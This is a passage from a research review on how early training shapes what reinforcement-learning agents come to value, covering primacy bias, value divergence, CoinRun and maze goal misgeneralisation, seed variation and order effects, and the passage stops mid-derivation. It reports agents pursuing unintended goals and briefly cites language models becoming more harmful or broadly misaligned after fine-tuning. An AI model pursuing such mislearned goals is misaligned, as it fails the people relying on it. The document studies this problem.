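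Kang and colleagues argue that resets alone cannot solve the problem, because resetting the agent does not correct the imbalance in how often transitions are drawn. They trained a SAC agent with ten updates per step on humanoid-walk, reset it at seven points, and measured the critic's error across the whole buffer every 100,000 steps. As training went on, the error on recent transitions rose sharply.

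Their remedy is to draw each transition less often as it ages, down to a minimum weight, and to add new layers, not shaped by the earliest data, to the critic during training. Without the minimum weight, old experience almost vanishes from training, which can harm performance. On two tasks, the combination improved final scores by 53% and 27% over resets alone. The full method also did well across 41 tasks, with three seeds each, but Kang and colleagues say they have not investigated in depth why it works.

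The count of draws overstates the case against resets, because a reset wipes out the effect of every earlier draw on the re-initialised layers. After a complete reset at step 800,000, a network draws each of the first 800,000 transitions equally often, so the earliest have no advantage over the others in that group. The newest transitions are still at a disadvantage.

Replay imbalance can't be the whole explanation either. In the experiments by Nikishin and colleagues, DrQ kept only its most recent 100,000 transitions, so its first experiences left the buffer early in training. Resets still raised its score by about a third, so continued replay of those experiences was not what held it back.

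### Overfitting or runaway values

Overfitting should leave an agent with accurate estimates for the data it has trained on and poor estimates elsewhere. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* by repeating the priming experiment on finger-spin, a simpler task in which a simulated finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 random transitions, made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them, and then resumed normal training.

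The value estimates were badly wrong even for the state-action pairs in the training data. They began at reasonable levels and then grew enormously, a failure called value divergence. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

Hussing and colleagues trace the problem to actions missing from the data. As in Q-learning, the critic's target includes its own estimate, here of the value of the action the actor would take next. The actor favours actions with high estimates, including some the agent has never tried. Suppose the critic overestimates one of these untried actions by 10. The target for the previous state is then 9.9 too high, and the update raises the estimate there. Because the estimates share parameters, the same update can raise the estimate for the untried action, which makes the next target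 higher still. In normal training the agent would eventually try the action and discover its real consequences, but during priming it collects no new data.

Two further tests support this account:

- When Hussing and colleagues forced the actor to stay close to actions in the buffer during priming, the divergence was much smaller, though it did not disappear.
- When they replaced Adam, the usual method for adjusting a network's parameters, with a simpler method, the divergence almost disappeared. Adam scales each adjustment using a running average of past squared gradients. A third method that keeps this average but drops Adam's other running average diverged even more.

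They treat the second test as preliminary. It worked with one type of artificial neuron, but with another, the simpler method made the actor unstable.

Hussing and colleagues' remedy is a one-line change to the critic. A critic turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer combines these into a value estimate. The change scales this list, as a vector, to length 1. The earlier layers can then no longer inflate the estimate by producing larger features, so the final layer sets its scale. After 100,000 priming updates, an agent with this change started learning immediately and had value estimates of a sensible size.

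The change also worked in ordinary training. On a set of 15 control tasks, agents with the change and eight updates per step did about as well as agents with resets and 32 updates per step. On much harder tasks with a simulated dog, resets alone did no better than random behaviour, while the normalised critic performed well with one update per step. Resets can help only if the agent has collected some useful experience beforehand, and the unmodified agent never collected any on the dog tasks.

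Value divergence doesn't fully explain the problem. When Hussing and colleagues raised the replay ratio from eight to 32, the agent with the normalised critic still performed slightly worse. Resetting the actor recovered much of the loss, and resetting the critic as well helped a little more. In hopper-hop, ordinary SAC with resets beat the normalised critic. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to guard against overestimation, and Hussing and colleagues suspected that this had made the agent too pessimistic to explore. With a single normalised critic, the agent outperformed full resets on that task, but using a single critic made learning unstable in some other tasks.

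### What the dispute means for learned values

The two groups agree that too many updates on too little data can damage an agent. Nikishin and colleagues had also seen value divergence, in an agent whose estimates stayed far too high for hundreds of thousands of steps, and their definition of primacy bias is broad enough to include it. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the agent learns its early data too well or fails to learn even that data correctly.

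If Hussing and colleagues are right, a heavily primed agent's value estimates explode because of how the critic computes its targets, and many other small samples could have had the same effect. The content of the first experiences may then matter little, and the agent has not acquired a lasting preference for them.

Timing may also matter less than the name "primacy bias" suggests. In ordinary training on humanoid-run with 32 updates per step, Hussing and colleagues saw value estimates diverge at arbitrary points, not only near the start. They conjecture that the cause is data that covers too little of the range of states and actions, however much experience the agent has. Early data is often narrow, so an effect of poor coverage is easy to mistake for an effect of timing.

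They also dispute how permanent the damage is. Many of their primed agents recovered after a delay that grew with the number of priming updates. In other runs, the estimates suddenly fell from very high to very low, and the critic's features lost most of their variety. Some of those agents recovered once they received new data, but others did not. This could explain why the agent on quadruped-run never improved, although that experiment also used a harder task and a tenth as many initial transitions.

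Hussing and colleagues found that catastrophic divergence was much more likely in environments where early rewards were small and uninformative. High replay ratios did almost no harm in some tasks, while in others the value estimates diverged at just one update per step. Two reward functions could therefore favour the same ideal behaviour but differ in how easily an agent's early training goes wrong.

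### Other signs of damage inside the network

Researchers have since looked for other changes in the network that they can measure directly. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on why networks lose their ability to learn, which is one proposed cause of primacy bias. Early overfitting is one of six internal problems it lists. The others are growing weights, saturated neurons that barely respond to their input, features that lose their variety, unstable gradients, and a loss function that curves too sharply for stable updates. The survey treats a high replay ratio as a cause of these problems.

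The problems can also cause one another. Klein and colleagues describe one possible sequence in which an agent's large and constantly shifting targets produce unstable gradients, which increase the weights, and large weights then lead to several of the other failures. An intervention that helps could therefore be acting at any of several points. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, for instance, the number of inactive neurons dropped steeply whenever the critic gained new layers, but the method also changed how often the agent replayed old data.

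In *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, Falzari and Sabatelli (2025) propose detecting primacy bias from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in its parameters. They summarise the matrix by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. In a quadruped task, the trace rose sharply early in training and then fell, even as performance kept improving. They interpret the rise as the network memorising early experience and the fall as the learned patterns becoming fixed. The pattern did not appear in a swimming task.

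Their remedy adds random noise to the parameters after every ten updates, with more noise for parameters that matter less to the current batch of data. Over five seeds, it reached an average return of about 850 on the quadruped task, compared with 780 for resets and 650 for ordinary SAC. On a humanoid task, the figures were 150, 120 and 95. All three methods reached about 350 on the swimming task, as expected if the bias was absent there. With either noise or resets, the agent failed to learn a simpler task, swinging up a two-link pendulum.

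These results link the pattern to tasks where intervention helps, but they don't establish that memorised early experience is the cause. Falzari and Sabatelli describe the current batch as the experience to keep and everything before it as what to forget. But the agent draws that batch at random from a buffer that includes its earliest transitions, so the noise doesn't specifically remove the influence of those transitions. The noise may work by keeping the network adaptable in general.

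### Priming a language model

*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar priming test on a language model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to reinforcement learning for language models. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

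Liu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter version of Llama on mathematical problems. In the normal condition, the model received one update for each batch. In the primed condition, it first received 200 updates on a single small batch and then trained normally on the remaining data. They tracked its accuracy on a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. By the end of training, the primed model had not recovered in mathematics. Both conditions also affected scores in unrelated subjects such as health and psychology.

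Liu and colleagues suggest the damage could compound, because a model that overfits early would write worse answers and then train on them. The priming test did not measure this, because its later training data came from an existing dataset. In that respect, the test is closer to supervised learning than the robot experiments are.

Resetting a language model's weights to random values would destroy what it learned from its original training text, so Liu and colleagues instead move the weights part of the way back to their values before the preference training. In one comparison on a set of school-level mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was 43.0% with the weights moved halfway back, 41.7% with no reset, and 38.3% with a complete return to the earlier weights. Their full method, which also reuses each batch three times and mixes in a second type of training, raised the average across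 six mathematics tests from 26.05% to 28.35%.

The differences are modest and concern mathematical accuracy, so they are not direct evidence of what the model prefers. But they suggest that a burst of early updates can have lasting effects even on a network that has already learned a great deal, so the problem is less likely to be limited to networks with random initial weights.

### Whether larger networks suffer less

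A larger network might learn from new data without disturbing what it learned first. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested this in supervised learning. They compared networks trained on the target data from the start with networks trained on something else first. Both groups then went through the same second phase, consisting mostly of the target data. At the end, they measured the remaining gap between the groups in performance on the target data.

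In the first set of experiments, small networks learned to classify images of digits, clothing or Japanese characters. Half of them trained for 30,000 updates on images with random labels before a second phase of 120,000 updates. Starting with random labels caused a clear loss of accuracy in narrow networks that persisted to the end of training, but it made almost no difference in the widest networks.

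By the end, the networks had lost most of their accuracy on the random labels. In the narrow networks, early training therefore kept impairing later learning even after the network had mostly stopped producing what it first learned. A test of whether a network still shows its early behaviour could miss this influence. Harwani and Zheng also found that narrow networks reused more of the same neurons in both phases, which suggests that wide networks have enough spare neurons to learn the new task separately. They don't yet know why the reused neurons are hard to adapt.

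The results for language models are less encouraging. Harwani and Zheng trained models with 100 million, 500 million and one billion parameters. Some started with English text, and others with computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second phase, three quarters of every model's updates used English. At all three sizes, the models that had not started with English ended with a higher error on it. Because the amount of training data grew with model size, the experiment does not show whether a larger model would be less affected than a smaller one trained on the same data.

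The models in this comparison also differed in how much English they were trained on, as well as when. English made up 87.5% of all updates for the models that began with English, but 37.5% for the others. Harwani and Zheng report that each phase was mostly long enough for performance to level off, which would make this difference matter less. But the largest model processed about 1.4 billion bytes of text, or 1.4 bytes per parameter, which is far less than developers normally use. Some of its disadvantage in English may come from too little training on English.

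The image experiments have a milder version of the same problem, since one group received 120,000 updates on the target data and the other received 90,000. But that difference was the same at every network width, so it cannot by itself explain why the gap almost vanished in wide ones.

Kang and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, a critic that began large often performed better at first but stopped improving too soon, and its error could explode at high replay ratios. A critic that began small and gained layers during training did better than critics that stayed at the smaller or the larger size. When the capacity was added mattered as well as how much, so the protection Harwani and Zheng found in wide image networks may not carry over to agents that collect their own data.

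### What a low return leaves open

All of the reinforcement learning studies judge agents mainly by their return, the total reward they collect. A low return shows that an agent is doing badly by its reward function, but not what the agent has come to value. Two agents might both score 300 on quadruped-run, one because it strongly prefers a slow shuffle and the other because it rates every movement about the same.

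Hussing and colleagues also recorded the critics' estimates, which are more direct evidence about learned values. But they reported averages, which don't show an agent's preferences. Adding 1,000 to every estimate would make the values absurd without changing how the agent ranks its actions.

The errors in these experiments are estimation errors. A fresh network succeeded using the failing agent's buffer, which shows that some of the agents already had enough data to correct their errors. An agent that can't learn to run is also not competently pursuing some other goal. To find out whether early experience can produce a different and stable goal, researchers would have to compare agents that all perform well in training, place them in situations where training didn't determine what to do, and check whether any disagreement between them survives further training.

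## Identical training runs that end with different goals

Two goals can lead to the same behavior during training and to different behavior later. If agents trained with the same reward function, tasks and algorithm then pursue different goals, the difference comes from chance. That variation is the baseline that any effect of training order has to exceed.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. In training, the coin was always at the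 right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

They trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common policy-gradient method with an actor and a critic, then tested them in levels with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels separated the two goals and made agents much more likely to go for the coin. Larger shares strengthened the effect. Even agents that had only seen coins at the end of a level picked up a misplaced coin somewhat more often than they would have by accident.

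Another task needed more varied training. Agents learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and they still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large. In a third task, agents got a reward for opening chests, which required keys. They trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they collected all of them before opening the last chests, although they could use only half.

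Langosco and colleagues report that these behaviours were consistent across several random seeds. They expected agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback. If one candidate goal is much easier to learn than the others, most runs should end up with it, whatever happens by chance early in training.

### The critic and the actor disagree

In the CoinRun study, Langosco and colleagues also measured learned values directly by showing the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The reward depended only on the coin, but the critic had learned to assign high value to the end of the level, where the coin used to be.

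The actor had learned something different again. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. An agent that followed those estimates would have stayed there, but this one went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

This is possible because PPO uses the critic only to train the actor, which chooses actions on its own. So an agent's value estimates don't always show which goal its behaviour serves, even within a single run.

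### A yellow gem or a red line

In a fourth task, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The training reward was for reaching a yellow line, and the test maze has none, so the reward doesn't determine which choice is right. Choosing the gem is goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

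Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced this preference for colour with the original code and several seeds, but they also found a flaw in the test. The program shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. Some of the apparent preference could therefore have come from agents that never saw the line.

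They built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares with pure colours, no dead ends and objects that stayed visible. Training an agent in it took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. Each had 10 million steps of training, and only the random seed differed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded two things:

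- To measure capability, they used the average length of an episode. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96.
- To measure preference, they used the share of episodes in which the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

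Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, while several equally capable agents had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Each test used 1,000 mazes, so the sampling error in each agent's score is less than two percentage points, which is too small to explain this split.

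The agents already differed at the time of the first test, but the difference became visible only with the green line. An experimenter who had run only the first test would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

### Which colour channel an agent uses

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain the split by how the agents receive colour. A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a combination of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either grid, or both. On a black background, the account makes these predictions:

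| Test | Agent that uses only red | Agent that uses only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Line, which looks the same as in training | Gem, because the line is invisible |
| Green line or yellow gem | Gem, because the line is invisible | Line, which looks the same as in training |
| Red line or green line | Red line | Green line |

A person watching the second test would say that one agent cares about colour and the other about shape. On this account, both agents are looking for the line they learned to find, but through different channels.

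The textured backgrounds had more of some colours than others, which may have made one channel more useful and led most agents to choose the gem over the red line. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines were much more alike, and the agents split roughly evenly when choosing directly between the two lines. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. How much the agents varied between seeds therefore depended on the background, even though the reward was the same.

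If the account is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but the first preference explained only 56% of the variation in the second. Another result contradicts the account more directly. A red line on black is visible in only one channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on it to choose a yellow line, which looks identical in that channel, over a red gem, but the agents split about evenly. They do not explain this result.

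It is debatable whether agents that use different colour channels have different goals. They might share one goal, "reach the line", and differ only in how they recognise the line. But their training never distinguished the goal from the cues for it, and in a new maze the agents competently go to different objects. This would more clearly be a difference in values if the agents recognised both objects equally well and still chose differently.

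### Equal reward in training

Each training maze contains one object, which is bright in both the red and green channels. An agent that heads for red can therefore take the same route and collect the same reward as one that heads for green. The two agents differ in how they generalise, as in the cleaning robot's choice between dust and blue doors.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that if an optimal agent's behaviour in training fits both the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The result does not establish how often this happens. The maze study shows that chance can determine which of the goals the agent learns.

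Not every difference between seeds is hidden in this way. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained PPO agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also got a reward for relieving internal "needs" that grew at every step. They could relieve these needs by seeing something new, picking up an object or opening the door. In one configuration, agents learned to solve the task in 11 of 20 seeds. When Metoyer turned off a step that rescales the learning signal within each batch, they learned to solve it in all 20.

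Some agents whose needs grew faster got stuck repeating an action that relieved one need, such as dropping the key and picking it up again. Nine such agents had an average discounted return of −0.94, while a route that solved the task could earn at least 0.97 in every layout Metoyer checked. Their low return would have identified these agents during training, but no such signal separates the agents that use red from those that use green.

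### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, then testing each agent on 11 pairs of objects. White is bright in all three colour channels, so the agents had more ways to learn the task.

Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. A third had no colour preference and did well in every test. In a separate group trained on red lines, one agent competently sought out a blue line when the alternative was green, although a red line on black contains no blue.

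A search through thousands of measurements will always turn up a few oddities. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider this almost certainly a statistical artefact because the margins were so small. A strong preference across 1,000 mazes is harder to dismiss. How often such preferences arise is much less certain, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

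A study with 20 seeds has only about a 4% chance of including a type of agent that occurs once in 512 runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether frontier AI models could have similar outliers, and note that retraining those models hundreds of times to find out would be infeasible.

*PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty training runs of small language models. Accuracy for a given model size was generally consistent across seeds, and the few outliers in accuracy also had sudden spikes in their training error, so an engineer could have spotted them. This offers limited reassurance about the odd maze agents, which differed in what they pursued even though some were as capable as the rest.

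### What the seed changes

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's seeds determined both the network's initial weights and the mazes the agent trained in. PPO also samples actions at random from the actor's probabilities, so two agents can take different actions as early as the first step and then see different things.

The study changed all of these together, so it doesn't show which one caused the agents' preferences to differ. Knowing the cause would help show how much experience shapes values. If the initial weights determine which channel an agent uses, its preference was largely settled before it had any experience. If the first few mazes determine it, a designer might be able to steer the agent by choosing them. To separate the two effects, researchers could train many agents with the same initial weights on different mazes, then train agents with different initial weights on the same mazes.

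The study shows path dependence but doesn't isolate the effect of order, because agents with different seeds also trained in different mazes. It also doesn't show how firmly the preferences were fixed, because nobody trained the agents further in mazes that separated the two channels.

Differences between runs can also come from timing. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent to reach cheese that was in the top left corner of a grid in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Two agents on this path could appear to have different goals because one was learning more slowly. This is a less likely explanation for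 the split between the colour agents, because they were trained for a long time.

### Variation between seeds in later work

Most later measurements of variation between seeds concern skill, not goals. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents receive the goal as part of their input, so failure means that they can't reach it. Two runs had almost the same average success in training, 0.39 and 0.37, but scored 0.67 and 0.39 in evaluation. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found a sharper contrast in speech recognition, where error rates across six seeds differed by only 0.04 percentage points on familiar kinds of recording but by 8.57 on unfamiliar ones. These results support the general pattern that runs can perform alike in training and still behave differently outside it.

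Studies of language models come closer to measuring values. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the same model and data gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. But fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

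*Why2Speak* (2026) found that the seed could matter more than the reward function. It compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, and measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. Three runs with the accuracy reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Three with the faithfulness reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages for the two rewards differ by about 0.06, while the results with the accuracy reward alone differ by up to 0.18.

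Other results are much more stable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning procedure five times with different samples of documents, and the variation was small compared with the effects of 0.3 to 0.6 it was measuring. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules to look for an alternative outcome in models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. No schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training error, so the data seems to have mattered more in that case than the path training took.

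### How large an order effect has to be

Suppose researchers train one maze agent on task A and then task B, and another on B and then A. The first ends up preferring red lines and the second green. If half of all agents prefer each colour regardless of training order, two agents will disagree half the time, so the result is not evidence of an order effect.

Suppose that, with ten seeds for each order, seven agents prefer red after one order and three after the other. If order made no difference and ten of the 20 agents preferred red, a gap at least that large would still occur about 18% of the time. A gap of eight to two or larger would occur only about 2% of the time, so an eight-to-two split would be reasonable evidence of an effect. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar argument about medical imaging, using simulations to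 show how variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

Averages can also hide this variation. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), 50 runs of one Q-learning agent on a simulated gene therapy task split into two groups, one tightly clustered at low returns and the other spread broadly over higher ones. The average describes neither group well. If a new training order moved some runs from one group to the other, the average would shift slightly, just as it would if every agent had changed a little.

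The baseline also has to come from the task being studied. A handful of runs might be enough to reveal an order effect in CoinRun, where seeds mostly agreed, but the same number would show very little with colour channels. The baseline depends on the training levels too, because a few levels that separate the goals can make the runs agree. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies ways of finding such levels automatically. The concern applies directly to *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which trained maze agents on the same goals in opposite orders but used only one seed for each sequence.

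## Maze agents trained on the same goals in opposite orders

Brown and Young trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze and then another, with equal training time for each. For many pairs of objects, they trained one agent in each order. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent went to. They deliberately varied the agents' training history, whereas only the seed varied in the colour-channel experiment.

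### One object in each maze

Each maze is an 8 × 8 grid. The program makes each square a wall with probability 0.2, discards the maze if any open square can't be reached from the others, and puts the agent and one object in random open squares. The agent receives the maze as a 128 × 128 pixel image and can move up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the object or after 200 steps.

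The object is a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible objects. Each stage of training lasts 3 million steps and uses a single object, such as a red cross, but the maze is new in every episode. All the agents learn by PPO, the policy-gradient method used for the CoinRun agents, and have a convolutional network (a neural network designed for images) with 4.8 million parameters.

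Brown and Young trained 298 agents in total. They trained the first 12 on one object each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy in a second stage on a different red or black object, which gave 96 more. They left blue objects out of the second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so they expected blue goals to give results equivalent to red ones. They trained the other 190 agents with a distractor, a second object that has no effect on the reward.

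### One rule or two goals

For the 108 agents without distractors, the same rule can produce the reward in both stages: +1 for reaching the only object in the maze, whatever its colour or shape, and −0.1 for any other step. Brown and Young still describe the stages as training on different goals. That description is also natural, because an agent that has learned to look for red crosses may have to learn something new when the mazes contain only black rings.

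The two descriptions differ on whether the reward function changes between stages. Under either description, two agents that train on the same two objects in opposite orders get the same reward for the same events, so a difference between the agents can't come from the reward code.

When the maze contains a distractor, the code has to specify which of the two objects earns the reward, so the reward function changes with the goal. The agents trained without distractors are therefore the relevant ones for testing whether a single fixed reward function can lead to different learned values. Brown and Young used only those agents when they compared opposite orders.

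### Scoring what an agent prefers

The tests included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The four colours and six shapes made 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, for about 8.2 million episodes in total. Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

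An agent that had only seen one object at a time could have behaved erratically with two. To check, Brown and Young tested whether a single score for each object could account for an agent's choices. They scored the objects with Elo, the chess rating system. The difference between two scores sets the odds of choosing one object over the other, and a difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

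Under scores of this kind, an agent that chooses A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, must choose A over C at 9 to 1. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, leaving out near-ties. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, so the agents' preferences were largely coherent.

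A high score means that an agent reliably heads for an object. Coherence doesn't show that the agent wants the object in any richer sense. For instance, the maze walls are black, so an agent that had trouble telling black objects from walls could get consistently low scores for all of them. The scores also measure behaviour, not the critic's estimates of future reward, and the critic and the actor disagreed in CoinRun.

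Brown and Young set the score for reaching neither object to zero, and most objects scored below that, meaning the agents typically ignored them. An agent that had learned "go to whatever object is there" would have earned just as much in training, but would also have gone to unfamiliar objects in the tests. Agents trained on more colours and shapes had a weaker tendency to ignore objects, so varied experience brought them somewhat closer to the general rule.

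### What carries over from the first stage

Brown and Young measured an agent's preference for each colour and shape by averaging its scores over all objects with that feature. Even after a single stage, some features had more influence than others. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Shape generally influenced preferences more than colour, with the cross having the most influence and black the least. Earlier research found a similar preference for shape in convolutional networks, so other architectures may rank the features differently.

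Preferences from the first stage lasted through the second. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It ended up strongly preferring blue objects, diamonds and crosses, even though it spent its last 3 million steps in mazes with nothing blue and no diamonds.

A single agent might prefer blue by chance, so Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a particular feature with agents whose first goal had a different colour or shape in its place but whose training was otherwise the same. The feature scored much higher when it had been part of the first goal, whether the two goals shared their other feature or had nothing in common.

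The results were different for features that appeared in both stages. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses did, even though both had spent 3 million steps reaching red crosses. Across the two-stage agents, a repeated feature gained value, and the new feature paired with it gained less than it would have if both features had been new.

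The training curves suggest a reason. An agent's performance often dropped when its goal changed, then recovered quickly. In some cases it did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. For example, an agent that heads for anything red will reach a red cross from the start of the second stage. Because it already collects the reward, further training does little to teach it about the shape.

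Brown and Young relate this to primacy bias and to other research on networks that lose their ability to learn. But primacy bias damages performance on later tasks, and an agent that reaches every red cross by following the colour red performs well. The effect of its earlier training shows only when a test separates the colour from the cross shape.

### Reversing the order

If an existing preference interferes with a new one, the order of two overlapping goals should affect the result. Since the second stage used only red and black objects, there are 28 pairs of objects for which agents were trained in both orders. The objects share a colour or a shape in 16 of these pairs and share neither in the other 12.

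When the goals shared a feature, reversing the stages could change the agent's final preferences significantly. The clearest example was the cross shape, which agents were often much less likely to value if it belonged to their second goal rather than their first. When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young saw no strong order effect. All 12 of those pairs combine a red object with a black one, so this negative result covers a narrow range of goals.

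Every stage had the same number of steps, but agents did not get exactly equal experience of each goal. An episode ends when the agent reaches the object, so an agent that can already navigate a maze completes more episodes in 3 million steps. It will usually have reached its second goal more often than its first. If anything, that should favour features of the second goal, so it doesn't explain why the cross did worse in the second goal.

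Chance is a more serious concern, because Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. They argue that the large number of sequences partly makes up for this, since many are equivalent apart from the particular colours and shapes. Having many sequences helps with averages, because if order made no difference, random quirks would be unlikely to favour the first goal consistently across many pairs. It helps much less with individual cases, such as the agent that went from red diamonds to red crosses.

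The sequences are also not independent, because all 96 two-stage agents without distractors began as copies of 12 first-stage agents. If the one agent trained on red crosses happened to give unusual weight to the shape, that quirk would carry over to all eight of its copies and affect seven of the 28 reversed pairs. Repeating the first stage with several seeds would show how much of the apparent order effect comes from particular first-stage agents.

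### Blocking in animal learning

Psychologists found a similar effect in animals in the 1960s. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a neutral signal, such as a light, predicts something important, such as food or a shock. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes experiments in which the animal first learns what a light predicts, then gets the light together with a tone, followed by the same outcome. The animal learns little about the tone, even after many pairings with the outcome. Leon Kamin, who studied the effect extensively, called it *blocking*.

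Kamin's explanation was that animals learn from an event only to the extent that it surprises them. Once the light predicts the outcome, the tone adds no information. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a mathematical rule, which they published in 1972:

change in strength = learning rate × (λ − total strength of all signals present)

The strength of a signal is how strongly the animal associates it with the outcome, and λ is the highest total strength that the outcome can support. Signals that appear together share this limit, so if the light has already reached λ, the term in brackets is zero and the tone gains no strength. The learning rate can differ between signals, so when two new signals appear together, the more noticeable one gains most of the available strength, an effect psychologists call *overshadowing*.

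When a maze agent is trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses, red corresponds to the light and the cross shape to the tone. The first stage trains both red and the diamond shape, so red has only part of the available strength when the second stage begins. The cross shape can still gain some value, so the blocking is partial.

Siegel and Allan note that the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a model of animal learning, is mathematically equivalent to the delta rule, a standard method for adjusting the weights of a simple neural network. This makes the likeness between agents and animals less surprising. But the Rescorla-Wagner rule has many known shortcomings as an account of animal learning, and its success with some conditioning experiments is not evidence that it will describe a deep network. Brown and Young therefore tested a related model directly on their agents.

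### Training as projection

The method *latent policy gradients* predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The agent's network has 4.8 million parameters, but the method represents the agent's preferences with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape in the tests. It then simulates how training would change those numbers.

An object is a list of zeros and ones, φ, with a one for its colour and a one for its shape. The value of the object is

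v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers that determines how strongly training on one feature affects that feature and others. In a maze with a single object, the model agent reaches it with probability

p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

In each stage, the method adjusts w in small steps to increase p, as reward would. It also adds a term, weighted by a constant τ, that favours some randomness in the agent's behaviour and so stops v from growing forever. The direction of each step is

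(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

The first factor reaches zero when v = 1/τ, and learning stops there. Call this target value V. The size of the steps shrinks as v approaches V, but their direction, Sᵀφ, stays the same throughout the stage. A full stage of training without a distractor therefore changes w to

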